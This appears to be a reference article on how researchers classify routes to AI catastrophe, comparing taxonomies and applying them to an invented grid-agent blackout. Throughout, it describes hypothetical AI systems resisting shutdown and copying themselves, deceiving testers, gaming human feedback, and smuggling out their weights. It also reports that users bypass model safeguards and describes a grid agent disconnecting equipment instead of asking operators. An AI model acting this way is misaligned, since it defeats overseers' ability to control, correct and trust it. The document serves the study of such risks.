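# Routes to AI catastrophe: how they are classified, and whether a safety plan must address them all

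## What is a route to AI catastrophe, and what is a safety plan?

A route, or pathway, to AI catastrophe is a causal chain that leads from the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI) to disaster. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI describe several. People could use AI systems to build weapons. A system could escape the control of the people who run it. A small group could use AI to take lasting power over everyone else, or competition over the technology could push states into war. Humans could also gradually hand over so many decisions that they have little say in how the world runs. A safety plan is a stated set of actions for keeping the risk of catastrophe low. A company, a government or a whole research field can draw one up.

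### Catastrophic and existential risk

Definitions of catastrophe differ widely in scale. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold at several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI models, it is enough that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Arguments about the fate of civilisation need the larger scale. The Californian definition also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so it excludes a slow loss of human influence, however extensive.

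Existential risks are the most extreme catastrophic risks. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity* by the research group Convergence Analysis, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *Existential Risks*, an earlier paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), draws a similar line between endurable disasters, which people can recover from or find ways to cope with, and terminal ones, which annihilate them or cripple them for good. A pandemic that killed fifty million people but left societies able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential.

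### Three endpoints

An endpoint is the final state that a route leads to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints and defines each more strictly than everyday speech does.

Extinction means that no human remains alive, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify. People live all over the world, and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. An argument that AI could cause extinction therefore needs a mechanism that would kill the survivors as well as one that would destroy institutions.

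In an irreversible collapse, humans may survive, but they permanently lose the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Recovery does not require restoring today's states or technology. Even a collapse that lasts for centuries counts as recoverable if people can still rebuild.

Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. People in such a world might still be numerous, healthy and rich. Delegating decisions to AI is not disempowerment as long as people can take those decisions back.

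A measure that prevents one of these outcomes may not prevent the others. A network of remote shelters stocked with food, seeds and medicine would make extinction less likely. It would help against collapse only if the people inside could restart industry and government afterwards, and it would do nothing for a population that is alive and well but no longer has any say in its future. Conversely, rules that keep a human in charge of every AI system would not stop one of those humans from releasing a pathogen.

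Sienicki and Sienicki put part of this into a formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe to which AI contributes, let E be arrival at any of the three endpoints, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C has a probability of 10% and that humanity would then have an 80% chance of avoiding every endpoint. The first term is 10% × 20%, or 2%. If there is also a 3% chance of sliding into permanent disempowerment without such a catastrophe, the total is 5%, and preventing every acute disaster would remove at most two of those five percentage points. Sienicki and Sienicki need the second term because they reserve the word "catastrophe" for a civilisation-scale disaster. On Chin's definition, a bloodless disempowerment could still count as a catastrophe, as a severe disruption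 of the political order. The formula only organises the probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate them.

Permanence is the hardest part to establish. A society that has not recovered by some date may still recover later, so anyone who claims that a loss is irreversible has to explain why recovery is no longer possible.

### The chain from a failure to an endpoint

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the route to disasters that strike and spread as a chain of steps. In an invented example, a utility company gives an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) control of an electricity grid, with the target of running it as cheaply as possible. The agent meets the target by running down reserve capacity, which is the initiating failure. The grid goes down in a cold week, and the failure spreads to communications, payments and food deliveries. Engineers cannot simply switch the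 agent off, because the company no longer employs anyone who can run the grid by hand. Because utilities on several continents bought the same agent, the outage grows into a catastrophe. If the survivors lack the knowledge, parts and institutions to rebuild, and never regain them, the endpoint is irreversible collapse.

Each step needs its own evidence. An experiment in which an agent mismanages a simulated grid provides evidence for the early steps, but little about whether societies could rebuild. Most such sequences probably stop before catastrophe, because backup supplies, other operators and emergency services are there to interrupt them.

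Sienicki and Sienicki also list the barriers that would have to fail on such a route. The system has to depart from its designers' aims, evaluation has to miss the danger or go unheeded, and containment (limits on the system's tools, permissions and network access) has to be too loose. The people who govern its deployment have to let it go ahead, intervention has to come too late, and preservation or recovery has to fail. A layer of defence is a safeguard that can stop a catastrophe even after others have failed. The number of layers is a poor measure of protection, because safeguards that rely on the same model, data or communications network may fail together. Some routes bypass a barrier altogether. If a terrorist asks an AI system for help and gets it, the system has followed its instructions, so making systems follow instructions offers no protection in that case.

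In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people step by step in the economy, politics and culture. Institutions hand important decisions to AI systems, and people lose the practical ability to challenge or revise those decisions, until they have no realistic way to regain it. This can happen without an accident that an emergency service could respond to.

Routes and endpoints both differ from risk factors. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential risk factor* uses Ord's definition of a risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. Suppose that the company behind the grid agent had cut its testing short because a rival was about to launch. Competition would then be a risk factor, and it would make other routes more likely too. The same pressure could lead another company to release a biology model with weak safeguards, which a terrorist group then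 uses to make a pathogen. Taking the agent off the grid would close the first route but leave the second open, while easing the competition would make both less likely. Some researchers put such pressures in a separate category, structural risk, though the category is disputed.

### Threat models

Nobody can examine every possible chain of events, so researchers divide the threats into categories, and many call each category a threat model. The term comes from computer security, where an analyst might assume that the attackers are a gang of hackers who want to steal files, know of one unpatched software flaw and have a friend inside the company who lacks administrator rights. A defence that works against this gang may fail against a stronger one, or against people who want to shut the network down. In AI safety, a threat model might be "a small group uses a chatbot to make a known pathogen"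 or "a system with a flawed goal hides it from its testers". Published schemes differ in how many categories they use and where they draw the boundaries.

Chin objects to the term because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead, and Chin uses "risk pathway modeling", which means mapping the steps from a source of harm to the harm.

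For example, the social media company Meta describes threat scenarios that could be enough to cause a catastrophic outcome, then tests whether its model would "uniquely enable" any of them, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Meta treats a scenario as an essential part of the whole pathway, which also involves much that lies outside the model. The evaluation criticizes Meta for not identifying the individual steps more precisely, for instance with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could produce it. A good test result is evidence about the scenarios Meta described, but it leaves open what would happen on a pathway nobody at the company thought of.

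### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. In Chin's example, a model contains knowledge of biological weapons (the hazard), someone releases a pathogen (the event), and mass injury and death follow (the consequence). Smaller-scale misuse is already common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports steep growth in misuse incidents, above all in cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery. It also reports that models which outscore PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks are already available, and that users can consistently bypass their safeguards.

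A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its designers or users did not intend, which can happen without anyone meaning harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one they intended. In another experiment, the problem was the reward, which came from human feedback. It made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

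Alignment is harder to define than misalignment, because a definition has to say whom the system is aligned with. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives a deliberately narrow definition, under which a system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This is now called intent alignment. It concerns motive, not competence, so an assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that their employer prefers them to oranges is still aligned. An intent-aligned system could even build an unaligned successor by accident. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a stock example of a system that lacks intent alignment, one that wants a great many paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

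Value alignment requires more than intent alignment, because a value-aligned system acts on values that are good for people in general, whoever operates it. If a swindler asked for a scheme to empty pensioners' bank accounts, an intent-aligned system would try to help, while a value-aligned one would refuse. Using "alignment" for both causes much confusion. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as acting in line with human "intentions, values, or norms", and note that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. By that definition, the system that helps the swindler is aligned with its user but misaligned with society.

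Loss of control means that AI systems gain power which humans did not mean to give them and cannot take back. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. They name three conditions: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. A system that ran a cloud computing platform, copied itself to machines its operators could not find and resisted every attempt to shut it down would meet all three. People more often worry that the harmful tendency would come from misalignment, but a person could also start this route by instructing a system to escape control.

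Other definitions are broader. The European Union's Code of Practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that ignored its shutdown command for an afternoon might fit that description but not the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concludes that loss of control still lacks a common, clear definition. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a permanent loss of control could lead to anything from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, but not always to extinction.

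### Three kinds of safety plan

A developer's plan is usually a frontier AI safety framework, in which the company commits in advance to if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company tightens its security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because early-warning tests had raised an alert, or because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. A developer decides how to train, test, secure and release its own models, but it has no authority over rivals' models or the laboratories that sell synthetic DNA.

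Governments can impose safety requirements on companies that would not adopt them voluntarily. California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties and must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law lets each large developer define its own capability thresholds, so this government plan depends heavily on the developers' plans. A state's legal authority is also geographically limited, whereas model weights can be copied anywhere once they are public.

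The *Singapore Consensus* comes closest to a plan for a whole field. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on research priorities in risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and society's resilience to failures that prevention misses. The last of these has been a separate heading since 2026. Casper and colleagues present it as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and it gives nobody the power to make a company or state act. However, a field can divide labour in a way that no single company can. One group can work on screening DNA orders while another works on tests that a model cannot recognise as tests. Casper and colleagues argue that only coalitions of companies or countries can address many of the risks that AI poses to society at large.

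These differences affect what we can fairly expect of a plan. It would be odd to blame a developer for failing to prevent a war between states, but much less odd to blame a government. If the whole field neglects a route, there may be nobody left to address it. A plan that addresses only some routes is partial, and Bengio and colleagues observe that developers' frameworks tend to cover only some of the risks. Whether that is a defect depends on how we should divide the routes, which determines what a plan has left out, and on whether a credible plan must cover every major route itself or may leave some to others.

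## How do researchers divide the routes?

Researchers who classify AI risks start from different questions, and the question largely determines the categories. Some ask who or what caused the harm, while others ask who should be held responsible, when the danger entered the system, or how quickly the disaster unfolds. One chain of events can therefore have several correct labels, each of which draws attention to a different part of the chain and so to a different remedy.

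### Who or what causes the harm?

In the late 2010s, most discussions divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this the prevailing approach and argued that it leaves out too much. They use "accident" to mean that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Both perspectives focus on the last step before the harm, and so do their remedies. The remedies for misuse are to keep the technology away from malicious people or deter them, and those for accidents are to make engineers more careful and systems more robust.

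Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and surroundings that make the last step towards harm likely. They illustrate it with a disputed explanation of the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking timetables, so a state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On this account, that pressure helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though nobody misused the railways, the trains worked as intended, and many of the decisions behind the war were defensive.

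AI could change incentives in a similar way. If it helped a state track an enemy's missile submarines, the enemy could no longer count on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In a crisis, the enemy would feel pressure to escalate first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems.

Incentives also affect how people build AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, so a better vision system would have made little difference. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

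A rough test for when to take the structural perspective is whether a change in one person's behaviour would have removed most of the risk. If so, it makes sense to concentrate on that person. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the incentives need to change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Legislatures, regulators and courts can change incentives within a country, but no authority has that power between countries, so governments have to negotiate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer structure as a complement to the other two perspectives rather than a separate category, so a single event can call for all three.

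*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the routes into four categories, each with its own type of cause. Malicious use is intentional, as when terrorists design a pathogen or a government uses AI for censorship and surveillance. The AI race is structural, because competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidental and include leaks and failures at the companies that build AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare with Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The cause of rogue AI is internal to the system, which may take a flawed objective to extremes, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive the people in charge of it.

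Hendrycks and colleagues suggest different remedies for each category. Against malicious use, they suggest better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. For the AI race, they propose safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. For organisational risks, they propose audits, several layers of defence and strong information security. For rogue AI they mainly propose research, since nobody yet knows how to control systems far more intelligent than people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe group organisational risks and rogue AI together as accidents. Separating them is useful because a company can pass every audit and still be unable to tell what goals its system has learned.

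*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats competition as an amplifier of risks rather than a category. Its three categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, the last of which arise as AI becomes part of economies and political systems. Amplifiers, which also include accidents, corporate indifference and failures of coordination, are similar to risk factors and make every category more likely and more severe. There is a case for treating competition as either a category or an amplifier, because a race between two states could lead to war on its own, while a race between two companies mostly does harm by making them careless about misuse and misalignment.

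Researchers also classify power concentration differently. Grey and Segerie count it as a systemic risk, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues discuss entrenching power through surveillance and censorship as a form of malicious use. The choice depends on whether one imagines a dictator deliberately seizing control or a market in which a few companies end up with it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control, so that heading covers both a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and a system that evades every attempt to shut it down. Google DeepMind classes the first as a mistake and the second as misalignment, and its other two categories are misuse and structural risks.

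Categories also influence which dangers seem largest. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Competitive dynamics was listed as a separate risk, and its average severity, 3.49 on a five-point scale, matched that of dangerous capabilities. The experts estimated that, if organisations took no additional measures, competitive dynamics had a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than the end of civilisation. Adding the two percentages could count the same catastrophe twice, since a race could cause one by leading a company to release a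 system with dangerous capabilities.

### Amodei's five categories

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, approaches the subject as a national security adviser might. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay imagines that a "country of geniuses" appears around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and who take ten actions in the time that other countries need for one. The adviser has five things to worry about:

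1. **Autonomy risks.** The country may have hostile or alien goals and be strong enough to dominate the world.
2. **Misuse for destruction.** The country may do as it is told, in which case terrorists could put some of its inhabitants to work.
3. **Misuse for seizing power.** A dictator or a rogue company may control the country and use it to dominate everyone else.
4. **Economic disruption.** Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth to an extreme degree, simply by being so productive.
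5. **Indirect effects.** The new technology and wealth could change the world so fast that they destabilise it.

Amodei introduces most of the risks on his list by assuming that earlier ones have been resolved. Misuse for destruction becomes the main worry if the AI follows instructions, and economic disruption if there is no security threat. He describes indirect effects as a "catchall for unknown unknowns" and introduces them by supposing that we have dealt with everything else. This order makes it easy to see which risks remain when one is resolved, such as the four that remain if the AI follows instructions.

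The two misuse categories involve different people. A lone terrorist may want destruction for its own sake and has few resources, while a government or large company already has power and wants more. Refusing to help users make pathogens defends against the terrorist but does little about a state that runs its own models. To prevent seizures of power, Amodei would deny advanced chips to the Chinese Communist Party, forbid democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and closely monitor AI companies, presumably including Anthropic.

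Amodei also warns that some of these defences work against each other. Building AI carefully takes time, which authoritarian states could use to catch up. Democracies could develop tools to counter autocracies and then use those tools against their own citizens, and an overreaction to bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

The catchall makes the list nominally complete, but it leads to no specific remedy, because nobody can design a safeguard against a danger they have not identified. Amodei hopes that trustworthy AI systems will help anticipate such problems, which assumes that the autonomy problem can be solved.

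### Who is accountable?

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, wanted a classification that leaves nothing out, and they borrowed the method from fault trees. Every question in their scheme has a yes-or-no answer, so every case of large-scale harm from AI must end up somewhere:

1. Is there one group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
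2. If so, did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. If they did, did they also expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. If they expected the risk, did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. If they did intend harm, were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

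Critch and Russell acknowledge that a classification can cover every harm and still be of little use. Sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every case but teach us nothing. They think a classification is worthwhile if it uncovers new risks or points to useful interventions.

Critch and Russell's classification adds most in its category for diffusion of responsibility. In one of their stories, companies adopt AI software that automates management, then almost every other job. Automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they are faster, and eventually a group of them supplies all its own materials, machines and transport. People live well at first, but by the time they realise that these companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot agree on when or how to shut them down.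 No single developer made the decisive mistake. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a small real precedent, in which trading algorithms from many firms wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes.

For this story, Critch and Russell propose institutions that monitor how algorithms behave across the world economy and check whether humanity can still shut them down or redirect them, since looking for an engineer to blame would achieve nothing. Some of their other remedies are more technical. To avoid impacts bigger than expected, a system could take into account how many copies of it are running. Advice to eat lunch in Central Park, for example, is harmless for one user but a nuisance if a million people follow it at once. For Type 3, they discuss systems that remain unsure what their users want and keep learning from how the users behave. Wilful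 indifference needs outside audits and standards that companies cannot ignore.

From Type 2 onwards, the scheme depends on what the creators expected or intended, which outsiders may find hard to establish. The scheme also classifies harms by whose actions led to them. Saeri and colleagues looked ahead instead, asking their experts who is responsible for addressing each risk. They defined responsibility by who can act, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The experts assigned most of it to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable.

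### When and how does the danger enter?

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) uses an older scheme, which classifies systems by how they became dangerous and at what stage. It combines four causes with two stages to give eight categories. The examples in this table are Yampolskiy's, and some are deliberately remote possibilities.

| | On purpose | By mistake | From the environment | Independently |
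|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | An army or a criminal designs a harmful system | Designers give the system a goal that conflicts with human values | Researchers obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | A self-improving system develops goals of its own |
| **After deployment** | A hacker reverses the objective of a system meant to cure cancer | The system misunderstands a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a bit that keeps the system friendly | A system that had passed every test stops pretending to be benign |

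The four columns correspond closely to the four types of cause in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. The grid adds timing, which affects when a safeguard can work. Testing before release can catch a badly chosen goal, but guarding against a later hack requires security and monitoring for as long as the system runs.

Yampolskiy considers deliberate design the most dangerous cause, since a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault. Yampolskiy also doubts that much could be done about it once AI is widespread. Critch and Russell object that the grid relies on a system's creators sharing one intention, which may not exist when many systems with different makers interact.

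*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from published frameworks, separates questions that Yampolskiy's columns combine. It records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. These categories work well for malicious use, which the literature consistently presents as intentional and caused by humans. They work less well for risks from interacting AI systems, where no combination of cause and intent accounts for more than about a third of the entries.

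"When" can also refer to a stage in the technology's development. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) classify risks by the level of AI (narrow, young or mature) and by agency, which may belong to humans, to the AI, to a human and an AI in relation to each other, to many agents or to none. They find that different catastrophes dominate at different levels, and conclude that safety measures have to suit the level. For example, a terrorist with a virus-designing program is a danger long before any AI could take over the world by itself. Even a good plan for one level may therefore need replacing when the technology reaches the next.

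### How fast does it unfold?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides existential risks by how the disaster develops. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent system that takes over because humans would interfere with its goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until one further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

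The accumulative route has four stages. A disturbance occurs, such as a software fault or a wave of faked videos. It spreads to connected systems and grows as they react to one another, until the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals have hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem might be manageable if the others were not making it worse.

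People usually describe such harms as ethical or social problems and contrast them with existential risk. If Kasirzadeh is right, the contrast is misleading, because work on disinformation or household cybersecurity also reduces existential risk. However, the scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how such a collapse could happen but not how likely it is. Societies repair damage between shocks, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. The case for the accumulative route depends on whether resilience would keep declining despite them.

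Accumulative risk resembles gradual disempowerment, but Kasirzadeh's route ends in a sudden collapse after a trigger, whereas gradual disempowerment needs neither.

### Scores instead of boxes

Chin objects to fixed categories because catastrophic risks have several features at once. Chin borrows an idea from psychiatry, where researchers have supplemented diagnostic categories with scales, and describes six risks on seven dimensions. The risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental harm; and geopolitical conflict. For most values on a dimension, Chin gives measures that apply to any risk with that value.

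The next table shows the profile of geopolitical conflict. "Variable" means that the dimension could take any value or matters little to this risk.

| Dimension | What it records | Geopolitical conflict | Measures attached to that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause the harm | Unintentional | Better accountability; analysis of why incidents happened |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Variable | None in particular |
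| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause the harm | Variable | None in particular |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause it | Variable | None in particular |
| Linearity | Whether the harm follows directly or through feedback and cascades | Non-linear | Hazard analysis of whole systems; policies that address structure |
| Reach | Whether the harm spills over to people who were not involved | Externalised | Impact assessments; rules that change incentives |
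| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of one | Second-order | Evaluation of how AI affects the real world |

In this profile, countries race to develop AI ahead of their rivals. The race raises tension, a minor incident sets off a confrontation, and war follows. The AI does not have to malfunction, and nobody has to misuse it, so three of the seven dimensions are left open. Chin compares this to the Cold War, when rivalry between the superpowers made local wars larger and more intense. Chin concludes that the useful measures have more to do with how states manage their relations than with how companies develop AI.

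Scoring routes on several dimensions can reveal similarities that are lost when each route is assigned to a single category. Most schemes put biological weapons and sudden loss of control in opposite categories, since only the first needs a malicious human. But in Chin's scoring they differ on only two of the seven dimensions, intent and entity. Both require a highly capable AI, so developers can get warning of either by testing a model's capabilities.

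Assigning the scores still requires judgement, and Chin acknowledges that other dimensions might be just as useful. A profile also leaves out the order of events, which Chin's pathway models describe.

### One blackout under every scheme

Suppose a company is racing a rival to sell an AI agent that runs electricity grids. Its testers find that the agent sometimes responds to conflicting instructions by disconnecting equipment instead of asking a human operator. A fix would take three months, but the rival plans to launch in six weeks, so the managers release the agent as it is. A utility installs it, and one winter evening the agent receives conflicting instructions, disconnects one substation after another and leaves several million people without power.

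The table shows how each scheme classifies this blackout. Some of the remedies come from the schemes themselves, and others are inferred from their labels.

| Scheme | Where the blackout lands | Remedy the label suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | An accident, with structural causes behind it | A more robust agent; regulation and liability that make early release less attractive |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race and organisational risk | Safety rules that bind both rivals; audits and a stronger safety culture |
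| Grey and Segerie | Misalignment, if the agent learned the wrong goal; competition and indifference as amplifiers | Better training objectives; less pressure to release early |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction | Reliability tests before release and monitoring afterwards |
| Amodei | Autonomy risk, as the nearest fit | Research on understanding and steering models; common legal rules for competing companies |
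| Critch and Russell | Type 4, wilful indifference | Outside audits and binding industry standards |
| Yampolskiy | By mistake, before deployment | Finding and repairing the flaw before release |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Narrow AI, with the agency on the AI's side | Safeguards suited to that level, such as limits on what the agent may disconnect |
| Kasirzadeh | Not existential alone; possibly one disruption in an accumulative route | Backup power, and fewer connections through which failures can spread |
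| Chin | Unintentional, incompetent, AI, single-agent, non-linear, externalised, first-order | Incident analysis, oversight of agents, hazard analysis of the whole grid |

Several of these placements depend on details. Under Critch and Russell's scheme, the blackout's category depends on what the managers expected. If they had read the test report and understood that a blackout was possible, they were wilfully indifferent. If they honestly thought the flaw was a nuisance, the blackout was worse than expected, and the remedy is to improve the company's forecasts rather than to audit it. Hendrycks and colleagues would also count the blackout as rogue AI if the agent had been pursuing a goal of its own, but a fault in handling instructions does not show that it was.

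The remedies also depend on different people. The developer can repair the flaw, and the utility can keep backup supplies and limit the agent's permissions. Neither can do much about the race. Addressing that would take a regulator or an agreement between the rivals.

If a hacker had instead sent the conflicting instructions on purpose, the last step would be misuse, and the attack would belong under "on purpose, after deployment" in Yampolskiy's grid. The original flaw and the race that led to its release would be unchanged. Repairing the flaw would have prevented both the accidental blackout and the deliberate one. Vetting customers, a standard defence against misuse, would have prevented neither, because the utility was a legitimate customer.

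A classification therefore affects what a safety plan appears to cover. If a developer divides its plan into misuse and accidents, it can repair the flaw, tighten its security and mark both headings as complete. But its rival still launches an agent in six weeks, perhaps with a similar flaw, and the utility can buy that one instead.

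## Where do the categories break down?

Categories can leave out a risk. In the blackout example, the developer's plan had only two headings, and the developer could mark both as complete without addressing the race with its rival, which fell under neither. Categories can also overlap, so that one event falls under several of them. Or they can be accurate but useless, if nobody would act differently for knowing which one applied.

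### Overlap

Most people who draw up these lists admit that the categories overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its three headings as "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals skilled people at most intellectual work, but says that the four are not a categorisation. In its example of a mixed case, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help smuggle out the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Shah and colleagues expect that combining the defences against misuse with those against misalignment will usually be enough, though some mixed cases may need their own defences.

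*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power among a few humans as separate families of scenarios, but notes that they can overlap. A scenario in which someone uses AI to seize a country would belong to both.

Grey and Segerie report that many of the more than 1,600 documented risks do not fit into any single category. Intent is often the hardest thing to determine, and *The AI risk repository* notes that descriptions of risks often leave it vague or omit it. Of the repository's entries on centralised power and unfairly shared benefits, 35% present the risk as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as something else. This may be because some of the writers were thinking of coups and others of monopolies.

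Overlap between categories does little harm if a plan applies the remedies for every category that fits. Treating two categories as the only options does more harm, because people then conclude that a disaster that was not misuse must have been an accident.

### Between accident and misuse

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to the oldest pair of labels for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as with any technology whose harms fall largely on other people. If such a company causes a disaster, Krueger argues, calling it an accident would excuse people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. But calling it misuse would make them sound like supervillains, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks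 most people are just somewhat selfish, and will accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger later clarified that the main objection was to treating the two words as a dichotomy.

In a long argument in the post's comments, Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper, disagreed about blame. He argued that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds like an excuse because it implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

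Much of this is a disagreement about connotations. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to find out what would remain of it without the disputed word by asking readers to compare two cases in which an AGI kills everyone. In one, the people who switched it on did not want this to happen, and in the other they did. Byrnes reports that newcomers tend to assume any talk of AI killing everyone must be about people who wanted it, and that they go on assuming this after repeated corrections. Anyone trying to correct them needs a way to distinguish the two cases.

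Rob Bensinger, another commenter, thought the terminology might be poor but the concepts were natural, because when an AI does something terrible, its developers either intended it or did not. Bensinger also resisted a suggestion to use "recklessness" instead, arguing that machine-learning researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about someone else, and that the discussion would shift from the AI's properties to its developers' psychology.

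Two people could agree on every fact about a disaster and still disagree about whether it was an accident. Krueger asked whether "intended" covers only the results people seek or also those they can predict, and holds that a known side effect is not an accident. Byrnes would call any bad outcome an accident if it came from an AI doing what its designers never wanted, even if they had been grossly negligent.

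A comment on the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives a finer legal scale with five grades, which the next table applies to the managers who released the grid agent.

| Grade | What the person knew about the harm | The managers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted it | They release the agent in order to black out a city |
| Oblique intent | Knew it would follow as a side effect | They want the sales, and know that a blackout will follow |
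| Recklessness | Knew it might follow | They have read the test report and launch anyway |
| Negligence | Should have known it might follow | They never asked for the test report |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | The tests were thorough, and the flaw did not show up |

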